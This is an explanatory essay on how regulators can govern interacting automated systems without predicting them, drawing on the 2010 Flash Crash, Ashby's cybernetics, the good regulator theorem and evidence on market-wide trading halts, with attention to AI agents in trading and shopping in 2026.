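# Governing interacting automated systems that cannot be predicted in advance

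## What is hard about governing automated systems that interact?

Governments usually control a risky product by examining it before anyone may use it. An aviation authority inspects an aircraft design, a medicines agency reads the trial results, and each approves the product if it expects it to behave acceptably. This works less well for automated systems that interact, because they can behave differently together than they do when tested alone. Securities markets have had this problem the longest. Programs have traded with each other there for decades, often too fast for a person to step in, and exchanges and regulators have gradually developed rules that limit damage without anyone having to foresee it. Those rules now interest people outside finance because companies have begun to release AI agents, which are programs that buy, send and change things on their owners' behalf.

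A few market terms come up throughout. An exchange is a marketplace, today usually a computer system, that matches buyers with sellers. A trader who is willing to wait places an order at a chosen price, and the exchange keeps it in its order book, the list of offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted. A trader in a hurry takes the best price in the book. Liquidity is the ease of trading without moving the price much. It depends largely on how many orders are waiting near the current price. A big sale uses up the buy orders from the best price downwards, and if there are few, the price drops quickly. High-frequency trading is trading by programs that buy and sell at great speed and rarely hold much for long. Many high-frequency traders are intermediaries, who buy from someone who wants to sell now and sell to someone who wants to buy slightly later.

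### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. Two regulators investigated: the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares. The CFTC's index of the official documents, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, shows that they released their joint findings on 30 September 2010, so the reconstruction took nearly five months. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, reproduces much of the regulators' narrative and adds a separate analysis of the trading records.

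The trouble began in the E-mini S&P 500, a futures contract whose value follows an index of 500 large US companies. It trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's (CME) electronic platform. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, on an already volatile day with liquidity thinning, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. The program was set to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. No trader had made a larger one-day change of position in the E-mini that year.

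At first there were enough buyers, including high-frequency traders, other intermediaries, and some investors who meant to keep the contracts. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between related markets, also bought the futures but sold the matching shares and funds, which spread the selling pressure to the stock market.

Intermediaries do not hold large positions, though. Kirilenko and colleagues had the exchange's record of every E-mini trade, with account identifiers, for that day and the three days before. The combined net holdings of all the accounts they classed as intermediaries never exceeded 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the program had to sell. The high-frequency traders began to sell what they had just bought, largely to one another. By the regulators' count, they traded more than 27,000 contracts in the fourteen seconds up to 2:45:27 but added only about 200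 to their holdings.

Meanwhile the other buyers had left, and by 2:45:28 the order book held buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the level at the start of the day. By then the program had sold about 35,000 contracts in thirteen minutes.

At that moment Stop Logic, an automatic safeguard on the CME platform, paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Many traders leave stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a certain level. Those sales can push the price down to the level of the next stop orders, and so on. Stop Logic interrupts this cascade by pausing trading if the cascade would carry the price outside a preset range (six index points either way for the E-mini). During the pause, traders could enter, change and cancel orders, but no trades took place. An auction like the one that opens each trading day then set a new price.

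Trading resumed at 2:45:33. According to May 2010 testimony by CME Group, which owns the exchange, the highest bid at the reopening was 1056.50 and the lowest offer was 1056.75. Over the next three minutes the price rose more than 40 points, to 1097.

Some individual shares kept falling after the futures had begun to recover. There were still hardly any buyers for the sell orders in these shares, which included many stop orders from small investors. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices. The exchanges later cancelled these trades. By 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back at its level before the drop, and most shares had recovered too.

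### Why knowing each program was not enough

The selling program carried out its rule and did not malfunction. Kirilenko and colleagues measured, second by second, how high-frequency traders' holdings moved with prices on 3, 4 and 5 May, and found that this relationship did not change while prices were crashing on the 6th. It did change for the slower intermediaries, whom they call Market Makers. Someone who had studied the high-frequency traders on the 5th would have had a fairly accurate description of how they would trade on the 6th, but would still not have seen the crash coming.

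This evidence covers only the average behaviour of a group of accounts, and individual firms may well have acted differently. The researchers grouped the accounts by trading pattern, not by reading anyone's code. People also still dispute who caused the crash. If investigators with complete trading records cannot agree afterwards on what each participant contributed, an official with only the programs would have had little chance of predicting this beforehand.

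Neither the 9% rule nor the fast traders' reselling looks dangerous alone, but together they formed a feedback loop. Suppose, with invented numbers, that traders exchange 10,000 contracts in one minute, so the program sells about 900 in the next. If the fast traders then pass those contracts around among themselves and volume rises to 30,000, the program's target rises to 2,700, although no new buyer has appeared. The rule used volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales, which is reasonable on most days. On 6 May, however, much of the volume came from traders getting rid of what the program had just sold them.

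Forecasts of interacting systems can fail for several reasons. The first is this kind of feedback, in which each system's output becomes another's input, so a modest push can come back larger. Second, small differences in the starting conditions can matter a great deal. The same sale would probably have done far less in the morning, when around a hundred times as many buy orders were waiting. To forecast the afternoon, someone would have had to know the order book and every participant's holdings almost exactly, minute by minute. Third, participants react to forecasts. If a regulator had announced at 2:30 that prices would collapse at 2:45, traders would have sold right away, and the forecast would have been wrong about the time and perhaps about everything else. Better data helps with the first two problems, up to a point, but does little for the third, because people have more reason to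 act on a more reliable forecast.

Some things could still be known in advance. Kirilenko and colleagues discuss a 2008 economic model by Huang and Wang in which markets crash without any bad news. Staying in the market all the time costs intermediaries money, so they keep their capacity to take on risk low, and occasionally a burst of selling exceeds it. A reader of that model could have known that such a crash was possible, but not when it would happen. Similarly, the designers of Stop Logic knew that stop orders can cascade, and they could choose a price range and a length of pause without knowing that a mutual fund company would one day sell 75,000 contracts with no price limit.

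### AI agents and where they act at the end of 2026

The selling program of 2010 followed a rule that fits in one sentence. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions, such as buying, sending messages or changing files, with little or no human approval of each step. Its owner gives it a goal and it works out the steps, so there may be no short rule for an inspector to read. An agent ecosystem consists of many AI agents, run by different owners, that act on one another through shared markets, services or data. A company that runs a thousand agents of its own can at least switch them all off. But when a shopper's agent haggles with a retailer's agent over stock that a third firm's agent is also trying to buy, no one controls all three agents.

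Large trading firms have hardly begun to use agents to trade. The Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), a body through which banks and other market participants set their own standards, reviewed the field in February 2026. *AI in Trading* (2026) describes the typical use as a module inside a conventional trading system. The AI estimates a price or how much is likely to trade, and ordinary code places the order, within price and size limits that are kept outside the AI. FMSB knew of no direct use in trading of generative AI, the kind that writes text and code, and called autonomous interaction between AI systems "not yet a reality" in financial markets.

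The FMSB's members have an interest in sounding well under control, but a regulator's figures are consistent with their account. *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026), a survey by ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator, counted 836 uses of AI. Ten were in algorithmic trading and three in high-frequency trading. About 17% of the 836 involved agents of some kind, mostly for the firms' internal use. Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England told a central bankers' conference in June that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. Her speech, *Agents of change* (2026), relies on the FMSB for its description of current use, so it is not independent evidence.

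By late November it had not changed much. Lyudvig (2026), in *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited*, reported that nearly half of the firms in a survey had generative AI in production. The traders in St. Clair (2026), *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, expected to keep their jobs for a while, partly because of the risk of rogue agents. (Traders are not neutral on this question.)

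Small investors have gone further than the professionals. *Claude Powers Nine of Ten Broker AI Agents* (Chmiel, 2026) describes a study of ten retail brokers and platform vendors that connected AI agents to live customer accounts between January and June 2026. Some let the agent view an account but not trade. Others, like Interactive Brokers, have the customer approve each order the agent drafts. A third group lets the agent trade by itself in a separate account with a limited sum. Robinhood, which has 27.4 million funded customers, opened accounts for agents in late May. The number of customers who could use an agent is a poor guide to how many do. No broker in the study let an agent deposit, withdraw or move a client's money.

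Nine of the ten launches in that study named the same AI model, Anthropic's Claude, as one that customers could use. Agents with thousands of different owners may therefore share much of their decision-making, and Breeden warned that agents which respond alike to the same triggers could amplify volatility when markets are under stress. Testing one agent on its own would not reveal this danger, because it depends on how many others act the same way at the same time.

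In shopping and payments, agents mostly still recommend and people still pay. Breeden described it this way in June, and Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, made much the same distinction in September in PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t* (2026). The companies involved are working to automate payment too. By late October, Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in production and expected the number to double within months, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026).

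Personal agents are spreading faster. On 2 December OpenAI gave Plus subscribers worldwide access to Dots, assistants that keep working on standing assignments after the user closes the app. Personal accounts had previously needed a subscription starting at $100 a month, according to *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026). *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) described the move as part of a contest with Meta's rival assistant. One example in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* is a Dot that notices a price cut on a television the user bought some weeks ago, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. US subscribers can also approve purchases that a Dot proposes and pay through a wallet in ChatGPT.

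In most of these products, a person still confirms the step that moves money. This safeguard may not last. Breeden thought it unrealistic to rely on a human in the loop for everything agents do, and much of the appeal of agents is that they can act without asking for approval.

### Approval in advance and the alternatives

Approval before use depends on ex ante prediction, a forecast, made before a system runs, of how it will behave. This is hard but worth attempting for a single agent, and tests will catch many agents that are faulty on their own. For an ecosystem, the examiner would have to forecast how the agent will behave among all the others, including agents that other companies have not yet released or will later update. Approving the 2010 selling program because it met its specification would have been correct, but it would not have helped prevent the flash crash.

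People who work in markets have already partly reached this conclusion. The FMSB review, written by practitioners, expects attempts to explain the inner workings of complex models to run into practical limits, and favours more monitoring of the models' outputs and more independent controls. Breeden widens the question from whether firms use models well to whether the system can observe and contain what the models do, and she raised the possibility of market-wide halts for AI trading. The Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, asks in *AI in Capital Markets* whether it would be appropriate to have more ways to act if interactions between models disrupt the market.

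The safeguards that do not depend on a forecast can be grouped under seven verbs. The people who use them need something different for each, such as a threshold, a record of who did what, or a party with enough money to pay.

- Halt activity when a measured quantity crosses a set threshold (a circuit breaker, of which the CME's five-second pause is an example), or stop a system, firm or market outright with a kill switch.
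- Slow orders or messages by a short deliberate delay, a speed bump.
- Cap what each participant can do, with pre-trade controls that block an order above a limit on size, price or exposure.
- Undo the action, or offset it with a compensating action such as a refund if it is past the point of finality, after which nobody can revoke it.
- Try out the system in a sandbox, where it can have little effect on the outside, or release it to growing groups of users with a check before each enlargement.
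- Revise the rules as experience comes in, for instance by means of a sunset clause, which ends a rule on a set date unless lawmakers renew it.
- Make someone liable for the harm, under strict liability even if they were careful.

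## Can a system be regulated without predicting it?

People can install a circuit breaker without knowing what will trip it. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped found cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), worked out what a regulator needs to cope with events nobody has foreseen. His book *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) treats regulation as a game and derives a limit on it that applies to both thermostats and governments.

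### Disturbances, responses and outcomes

The game has two players and a table that both can see. One player, representing whatever disturbs the system, picks a row. The other, the regulator, sees that choice and then picks a column. The cell where the row and column meet is the outcome. The regulator wants to keep the outcomes within a small acceptable set, ideally a single outcome. The invented table below has eight disturbances and two responses.

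| Disturbance | Response X | Response Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | a | b |
| 2 | b | a |
| 3 | c | d |
| 4 | d | c |
| 5 | e | f |
| 6 | f | e |
| 7 | g | h |
| 8 | h | g |

Ashby requires that no outcome appear twice in the same column of the table, so if the regulator always gives the same response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Without this condition, the game could be too easy, because one response might deal with several disturbances.

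The regulator ends up with one cell in each of the eight rows. Each outcome appears at most once under X and once under Y, so it can fill at most two of those eight cells. At least four different outcomes must therefore occur. The regulator can achieve this minimum by answering odd-numbered disturbances with X and even-numbered ones with Y, which leaves only a, c, e and g.

In general, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. Ashby's word for the number of distinct possibilities is variety, and he usually measures it by its logarithm, which turns the division into a subtraction:

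log(outcomes) ≥ log(disturbances) − log(responses)

Measured in bits, using logarithms to base 2, the example becomes 3 − 1 = 2 bits, or four outcomes. Under this relation, called the law of requisite variety, the regulator would need eight responses to hold the outcome to a single value against eight disturbances. In Ashby's example, a press photographer photographing twenty subjects, all different in distance and light, needs a camera with at least twenty settings.

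The law is a fact about tables, so no new device can get round it. It gives only the minimum number of outcomes that a regulator must leave possible. If the table is badly arranged, more will remain, and we can't tell from their number whether they are harmless.

The limit also applies to rates. An exercise in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* describes a ship whose bridge can order one of nine engine speeds every five seconds and one of fifty rudder positions every second, which is about 6.3 bits per second in total. If gusts, shoals and traffic bring in more variety than this, some of it will affect the ship however good the captain is. Similarly, a supervisor who can choose among four actions once a minute supplies two bits a minute, however many trading programs or AI agents she is watching.

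### More responses or fewer disturbances

A regulator that faces too much variety can acquire more responses, or it can let fewer disturbances in. Ashby illustrates the two options with a fencer and a tortoise. The fencer wears no armour and must watch the opponent and parry each thrust, which takes good eyes and a lot of training. The tortoise has a shell that reduces many kinds of blows and bites to almost nothing, so it doesn't need to know which kind is coming. An exchange uses the fencer's method when its surveillance staff investigate each odd pattern and choose a remedy, and the tortoise's when it blocks every order above a certain size.

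Sometimes neither is feasible. Ashby mentions lowering one's standards as a rather trivial way out, and says the only remaining hope is to discover that the disturbances vary less than they seem to. This happens when their parts are not independent. Suppose each of a thousand AI agents can either sell or hold. If they decide independently, there are 2^1000 possible patterns, or 1,000 bits of variety. If they all run on the same model and decide alike, there are two patterns, or one bit.

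By this count, the identical agents that Breeden warned about are far easier to regulate, because a regulator needs very few responses to agents that act alike. But the law concerns the number of kinds of disturbance, not their size, and a thousand agents selling together cause a very large disturbance. At least one of the regulator's responses must be strong enough to counter it.

### A halt as a crude response

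A halt breaks the table's condition that no outcome repeats within a column. If "halt" replaces response Y, all eight rows in that column have the same outcome, a closed market. Ashby extends the law to cases where each outcome can appear up to k times in a column. The minimum number of outcomes is then the number of disturbances divided by the product of k and the number of responses. For a halt, k is eight, so this response alone could remove all the variety.

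The regulator then no longer has to identify the disturbance. Suppose that outcomes a to e are tolerable and f to h are not, and that the regulator leaves the market alone (response X) for disturbances 1 to 5 and halts it for 6 to 8. It only has to distinguish these two groups, which takes one bit of information, whereas identifying one of the eight disturbances would take three.

Trading halts have the drawback of being crude. A halt stops a runaway program, but it also stops a pensioner who needs to sell some shares that day. It keeps disturbances from reaching the price, but traders still have their reasons for wanting to sell, and they may queue up or go to a venue that is still open. We can't tell from Ashby's table whether real trading halts calm a market, because that depends on what traders do in the meantime.

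Whoever designs a halt must still know in advance what happens when everything stops under each disturbance. A designer who wanted to give each disturbance its own remedy would have to know the effects of every available response, including its effects under disturbances that have never occurred.

### Acting on the cause or on the error

In the game, the regulator sees the disturbance before it has any effect, as when a mouse sees a cat in time to reach its hole. Many regulators can't do this. The thermostat of a heated water bath can't detect that someone is about to put in a cold flask, so it reacts only when the water starts to cool. Ashby calls a regulator error-controlled if it reacts to measured deviations without anticipating their causes. A circuit breaker triggered by a fall in a price index is also error-controlled, so it can't act until the index has fallen.

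Ashby argued that error control can never be perfect, because the regulator gets information about a disturbance only through the deviation it causes. The steadier a thermostat keeps the temperature of water, for example, the less information that temperature carries about what is disturbing it. If the temperature never moved, the thermostat would have nothing to act on.

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) uses a cow to illustrate the difference between responding to an error and responding to its cause. If the cow's blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat, but this reflex starts only after the blood has cooled. When ice-cold air blows past the cow, however, a thermometer in its brain shows a rise in temperature with no fall before it, because nerves in the skin sense the cold air and the cow starts heating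 before its blood cools. Conant and Ashby call error control "primitive and demonstrably inferior" and describe the blood-temperature reflex as a reserve.

A reserve is still worth having, and partial success is often enough. Ashby points out that many harms come in degrees. An animal can lose a good deal of water before it dies of thirst, and if it drinks halfway to that point, it has been uncomfortable but survives. Small errors provide the information that prevents large ones, but only if they come first and the system survives them. There is no such warning when an AI agent publishes a hospital's patient records, because the first error does all the harm.

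Ashby also describes a regulator that receives even less information, only a signal that is either good or bad. While the signal is bad, the regulator keeps changing its own settings, at random if necessary, and it stops when the signal turns good. The regulator and the system it is connected to can settle only when both are at rest, so they can settle only in a good state. Ashby called this method "hunt and stick". It requires no theory of what went wrong, but the system may pass through many bad states first, and the regulator needs many settings to try. An authority that amends a rule after every failure, and only then, is using roughly the same method, though very slowly.

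### What delay costs

An error-controlled regulator starts to respond only after the loss has crossed a threshold, and the response takes time. If the loss is L at the threshold and grows exponentially at a constant rate r, it reaches L × e^(rT) by the time the response takes effect, where T is the total time needed to notice, decide and act.

If a loss doubles each minute, its growth rate r is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69 per minute. During a five-minute response, the loss grows by a factor of 2⁵, or 32, so a safeguard that triggers at $1 million stops the loss at $32 million.

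Lowering the trigger helps less than responding faster. Halving the trigger to $500,000 still leaves a final loss of $16 million, whereas halving the response time to two and a half minutes reduces the loss to about $5.7 million. To keep the final loss to $1 million with a five-minute response, the trigger would have to be $31,250, which ordinary fluctuations might set off constantly. Slowing the growth works as well as responding faster because, for a given trigger, the final loss depends only on the product rT. This is a reason to slow and cap activity even where someone can also halt it.

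No real loss grows like this for long, because buyers return or the money runs out. But while the loss is growing, a person may have no time to intervene, as in the last seconds before the CME paused trading in 2010.

Delay causes different trouble when a safeguard steers a system instead of stopping it. Imagine a platform that charges AI agents a fee, which it raises when traffic is above a target and lowers when traffic is below. Let x be the deviation from the target, and suppose that the correction is proportional to the deviation as it was a time T ago:

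dx/dt = −k × x(t − T)

The gain k is the strength of the correction. With a gain of 0.5 per minute, the platform corrects at a rate of half the measured deviation per minute. With no delay, any positive gain brings x back to zero. With a delay, there is a borderline at which x keeps oscillating at a constant amplitude. We can find it by trying x = cos(ωt). The left side of the equation is then −ω sin(ωt). The right side is −k cos(ωt − ωT), which expands to −k cos(ωT) cos(ωt) − k sin(ωT) sin(ωt). The two sides are equal at all times only if cos(ωT) = 0 and ω = k sin(ωT). The smallest solution is ωT = π/2, which gives ω = k and therefore kT = π/2, or about 1.57.

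The swings die out if kT is below π/2 and grow if it is above. At the borderline, the correction is a quarter of a swing late, so it is strongest just as traffic passes through the target. People do the same with an unfamiliar shower when they keep turning the tap because the hot water hasn't arrived yet. With a five-minute delay, the gain must stay below about 0.31 per minute, so a platform that corrected at 0.5 per minute would make the swings worse.

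The two calculations combine when the deviation also grows by itself at rate r, so that dx/dt = r × x(t) − k × x(t − T). A similar analysis shows that no gain can stabilise this system unless rT is below 1. Otherwise, any correction is either too weak to keep up with the growth or strong enough to set off growing swings. For something that doubles every minute, the correction has to arrive within about 87 seconds. If it can't, steering won't stabilise the system, but a halt may still work because it removes the growth itself.

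### Must a good regulator be a model?

Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper seems to contradict much of this. If every good regulator must be a model of its system, then a price threshold, which is clearly not a model of a market, should not be able to regulate one. Conant and Ashby themselves concluded that their theorem made model-building compulsory, where before it had been optional.

Conant and Ashby proved a narrower claim. In their setup, the system's state and the regulator's action together determine the outcome. They count regulation as successful when the entropy of the outcomes, a measure of how widely they are spread, is as low as possible. They prove that the simplest regulator that achieves this minimum always takes the same action in the same state, so its action is a mathematical function of the state.

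The proof starts with a regulator that, in some state, tosses a coin between two actions that lead to different outcomes. If it always chose the action whose outcome is more common overall, the outcomes would be less spread out, so the coin-tossing regulator is not the best possible. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) gives an example with three equally likely states and a coin toss in one of them. The favoured outcome occurs five times in six, which gives an entropy of about 0.65 bits. If the regulator always chooses the action that leads to the favoured outcome, that outcome occurs every time and the entropy is zero. If both actions lead to the same outcome, the toss is harmless but unnecessary, so the simplest regulator omits it.

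"Model" is a generous word for such a function. *A Straightforward Explanation* points out that the function may be constant, so a regulator that does the same thing whatever happens, such as a market that never opens, can satisfy the theorem. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee a good result. By this measure, a thermostat that reliably heats a living room to 350°F is a good regulator. Conant and Ashby concede that some optimal regulators are not models, but dismiss these as unnecessarily complex.

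Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, calls the original theorem paper's title and summary perhaps the most misleading he has seen on a mathematics paper. He also notes that the proof assumes a regulator with perfect knowledge of the system's state, which no market supervisor has. The theorem is about the best possible regulator, and nobody claims that a circuit breaker is one. The internal model principle, a related result from control theory, is about perfect regulation, which error control by design does not attempt. As *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) summarises the principle, a controller can regulate perfectly against a class of disturbances only if it contains a copy of the process that produces them.

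Wentworth then identifies four conditions that together require a regulator to contain a model. The regulator must make the best possible decisions. It must store early information until later information arrives, and it must store as little as possible. Finally, the later information may assign it any of a range of tasks, varied enough that any difference in the probabilities it assigns to the system's states would matter for at least one of them. What the regulator stores must then be equivalent to a full set of probabilities for the state of the system, given the early information. A circuit breaker has one task and stores almost nothing, so the result doesn't apply to it. A financial authority that has to be ready for many kinds of crisis comes much closer to meeting the conditions, and it probably does need a model.

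Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, repair the theorem so that it covers every regulator. They call a regulator good if, from some set of starting conditions, it and its environment stay within acceptable states for ever. They prove that an observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently. These beliefs may be trivial. A doorstop, their example, has only one internal state, so it can only "believe" for ever that the door is where it should be. At the other extreme is a detective who questions witnesses and rules out suspects. Conant and Ashby thought designers should always begin by building a model, but Virgo and colleagues do not think this follows from their theorem.

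A circuit breaker that monitors one price index can work without an internal model of the market because its designers already knew something about the market, such as how far prices move on an ordinary day. That knowledge can go out of date. Conant and Ashby note that if the statistics of a system change, the best regulator has to change with them. A threshold that suits this year's AI agents may be wrong for next year's, and the breaker cannot detect this.

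## Do trading halts calm markets?

Ashby's table leaves out how traders react to a halt. If they rush to sell before trading stops, or return more frightened, a halt could make a crash worse. US exchanges have been able to halt trading across the whole market since 1988, but they did so on only one day in the first three decades. Most of the evidence therefore comes from a few weeks of turmoil in a few countries.

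### How the halts work

As Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) describe it in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, the US rule compares the S&P 500 with its close on the previous day. When the index is down 7%, trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes. It stops for another 15 minutes at 13%, and at 20% the exchanges close for the day. After 3:25 p.m. only the 20% threshold still applies, since trading ends at 4 anyway. (Regulators adopted these percentages as a pilot and later made them permanent.)

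A separate US rule, Limit Up-Limit Down, was introduced after the Flash Crash and covers individual shares. The exchanges track each share's average price over the last five minutes and allow trades only within a band around it, which for most large companies is 5% either way. If the average is $40, nobody can sell below $38. If sellers are still stuck at the bottom of the band after 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. The rule prevents a share from losing 60% of its price in a few minutes, as some did in 2010.

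South Korea's exchange halts its main market when KOSPI, the benchmark share index, has been down more than 8% for over a minute. According to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker amid big tech sell-offs* (2026), the halt lasts 20 minutes and a 10-minute auction follows. A 15% fall leads to the same halt and auction, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day.

Korea also has a milder measure, the sidecar, which usually comes first. It applies to program trading, in which computers place orders for many shares at once, often to profit from a gap between the prices of futures and shares. Such trades spread a fall in the futures to the shares, as the arbitrageurs' trades did on 6 May 2010. The sidecar interrupts this process. When futures on the KOSPI 200 index have been up or down by at least 5% for one minute, the exchange suspends program orders in that direction for five minutes,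 as Lee (2026) explains in *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high*. Individual investors can still place ordinary orders, and the futures keep trading.

Full halts normally end in an auction. Traders enter orders for a while without any trades taking place, and the exchange then picks the single price at which the most shares can change hands. Suppose buyers want 200 shares at up to $101, another 300 at up to $100 and another 400 at up to $99. Sellers offer 300 shares at $98 or more, another 300 at $99 or more and another 300 at $100 or more. At $100, only 500 shares can trade, because that is all buyers want. At $99, buyers want 900 and sellers offer 600, so 600 can trade, more than at any other price. The exchange therefore trades all 600 at $99.

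The best argument for trading halts is that they give buyers time to arrive. In ordinary trading, a hurried seller can trade only with the buy orders already in the order book. In an auction after a halt, the same sell order can also match with orders from buyers who arrived during the pause. This argument holds even if nobody calms down, as long as some buyers are slower than the sellers.

### From the 1987 crash to the first US halt

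On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell 508 points, or 22.6%. A presidential commission under Nicholas Brady recommended market-wide trading halts, and the exchanges introduced them the next year, to be triggered when the Dow fell by a set number of points.

The first halt came on 27 October 1997. At 2:36 p.m. the Dow was down 350 points and trading stopped for 30 minutes. Prices fell rapidly when trading resumed at 3:06. By 3:30 the Dow was down 550 points, and the exchanges closed early. The market stabilised the next day.

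Share prices had risen so much since 1987 that 350 points was now a fall of only 4.54%. The designers of the rule then replaced points with percentages and allowed much larger falls before a halt.

After trading resumed, the Dow's loss grew from 350 points to 550 in 24 minutes. The news may have been bad enough to cause this even without the halt. Traders who had been unable to sell for half an hour may also have sold as soon as they could because they feared a second halt. This would be an example of the magnet effect, the tendency of a price to move faster towards a halt threshold because traders expect the halt.

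### A model of the magnet effect

The 2017 paper was a draft. The final version, *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024), appeared in the *Journal of Finance* under the same title, with Hao Xing as an additional author. Its model shows how a magnet effect can arise even if nobody panics.

The draft's version has one share, one safe bond and two investors, who can trade at any moment until the end of the day. Each values his final wealth by its logarithm, so losing everything is infinitely bad. One investor judges the company's prospects correctly, while the other becomes more hopeful after good news and gloomier after bad news. After a run of bad news, the investor with the correct view is therefore often the more optimistic one, and he borrows money to hold more shares.

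Without a circuit breaker, the price is an average of what the two investors think the share is worth, weighted by their wealth. Suppose the optimist values it at $100 and has 90% of the money, while the pessimist values it at $90. The price is then about $99. (These numbers are invented.)

If a rule closes the market for the rest of the day once the price has fallen by a certain percentage, an investor with debts can no longer sell shares when things get worse, and he could lose everything. The optimist will not accept that risk on any terms, so he has to be out of debt by the time the market closes. He therefore has to sell to the pessimist, who will pay only $90. As a result, the price at the threshold depends entirely on the pessimist's opinion, although he has just a tenth of the money.

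Both investors know this in advance. The optimist starts reducing his debt before the price nears the threshold, and the price moves from the average towards the pessimist's valuation as the threshold gets closer. Bad news then lowers the price both because the company is worth less and because a halt has become more likely. So volatility rises near the threshold, and the price is more likely to reach it than without the rule.

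The draft reports that the circuit breaker amplifies volatility more when the pessimist has less money, because the price then has further to fall. In the example, it can fall $9 if he has a tenth of the money but only $5 if he has half. A regulator who picks a threshold by studying years without a circuit breaker will also underestimate how often the price will reach it, and may set it much too tight. A tight threshold does make extremely large price swings within a day less likely, because trading stops. Whether the rule calms the market in this model therefore depends partly on whether one measures the distance between the day's high and low or how much prices fluctuate in between.

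The two versions differ on whether a circuit breaker leaves investors better off. In the 2017 draft it only hurts them, because it stops them from passing risk to those more willing to bear it. In the 2024 article it can also help. People trade partly to share risk and partly because they hold mistaken beliefs, and a halt that limits irrational speculation may save them from losses. Whether the halt helps overall depends on which motive matters more, and I doubt that anyone could measure this in a real market during a sell-off.

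Chen and colleagues also tested the model on S&P 500 futures. The data supported its predictions that, near the threshold, volatility and trading activity rise and large falls become more likely relative to large rises. The test can't have included many days near the threshold, though, because the index has seldom come close to a 7% fall. Traders would probably also be nervous after a 6% fall even without a threshold at 7%.

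The model also leaves out most of the problems halts are meant to address, because its market has no thin order books and no investors who lack information that others have. Chen and colleagues omitted these deliberately, to isolate the harm halts cause. They cite Greenwald and Stein, who argued in 1991 that a halt can help when traders lack information. After a halt, the model's market also stays closed until the end of the day, which is closer to the US rule for a 20% fall than to the 15-minute pause for a 7% fall. A trader who expects to be able to sell again in 15 minutes has less reason to sell before the halt.

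### China in 2016 and the United States in 2020

China's securities regulator introduced a circuit breaker in January 2016, after extreme price movements the year before. A 5% fall in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index fell 5%, then reached the 7% threshold seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it reached both thresholds again, and the trading session lasted half an hour. The regulator suspended the rule that day, after four trading days.

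The two thresholds were only two percentage points apart. When trading resumed after the first halt, traders knew that a small further fall would stop them from trading until the next day, the situation in which the model predicts a strong magnet effect. But Chinese investors also had other reasons to sell. The CSI 300 rose the day after the suspension but then fell again, and by the end of January it was well below its level on the 7th.

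In the United States, the first two thresholds are six percentage points apart. In March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, the S&P 500 reached the 7% threshold four times in eight trading days.

| Date | Halt began (Eastern time) | S&P 500 at the close | Next trading day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −7.6% | +4.9% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.5% | +9.3% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.0% | +6.0% |
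| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −5.2% | +0.5% |

The index closed below the halt level on three of the four days, but its fall never reached 13%, so nothing like China's seven-minute collapse followed. On 16 March the halt came one second after the opening bell, so traders had almost no time during the session to race to sell before it. Governments and central banks were announcing emergency measures throughout that fortnight, and these probably contributed far more to the rises on the following days than a 15-minute pause did.

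### Korea's halts in 2026

Korea had more cases in one year than the United States had in more than three decades. The halt on 6 November, three minutes after the market opened, was the exchange's tenth of the year, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). That total may include a halt on 15 October of Kosdaq, the country's secondary market. The total apparently still stood at ten on 4 December, when KOSPI closed down 5.01% (김, 2026, *코스피, 7거래일 만에 상승세 꺾여…5% 급락 마감*).

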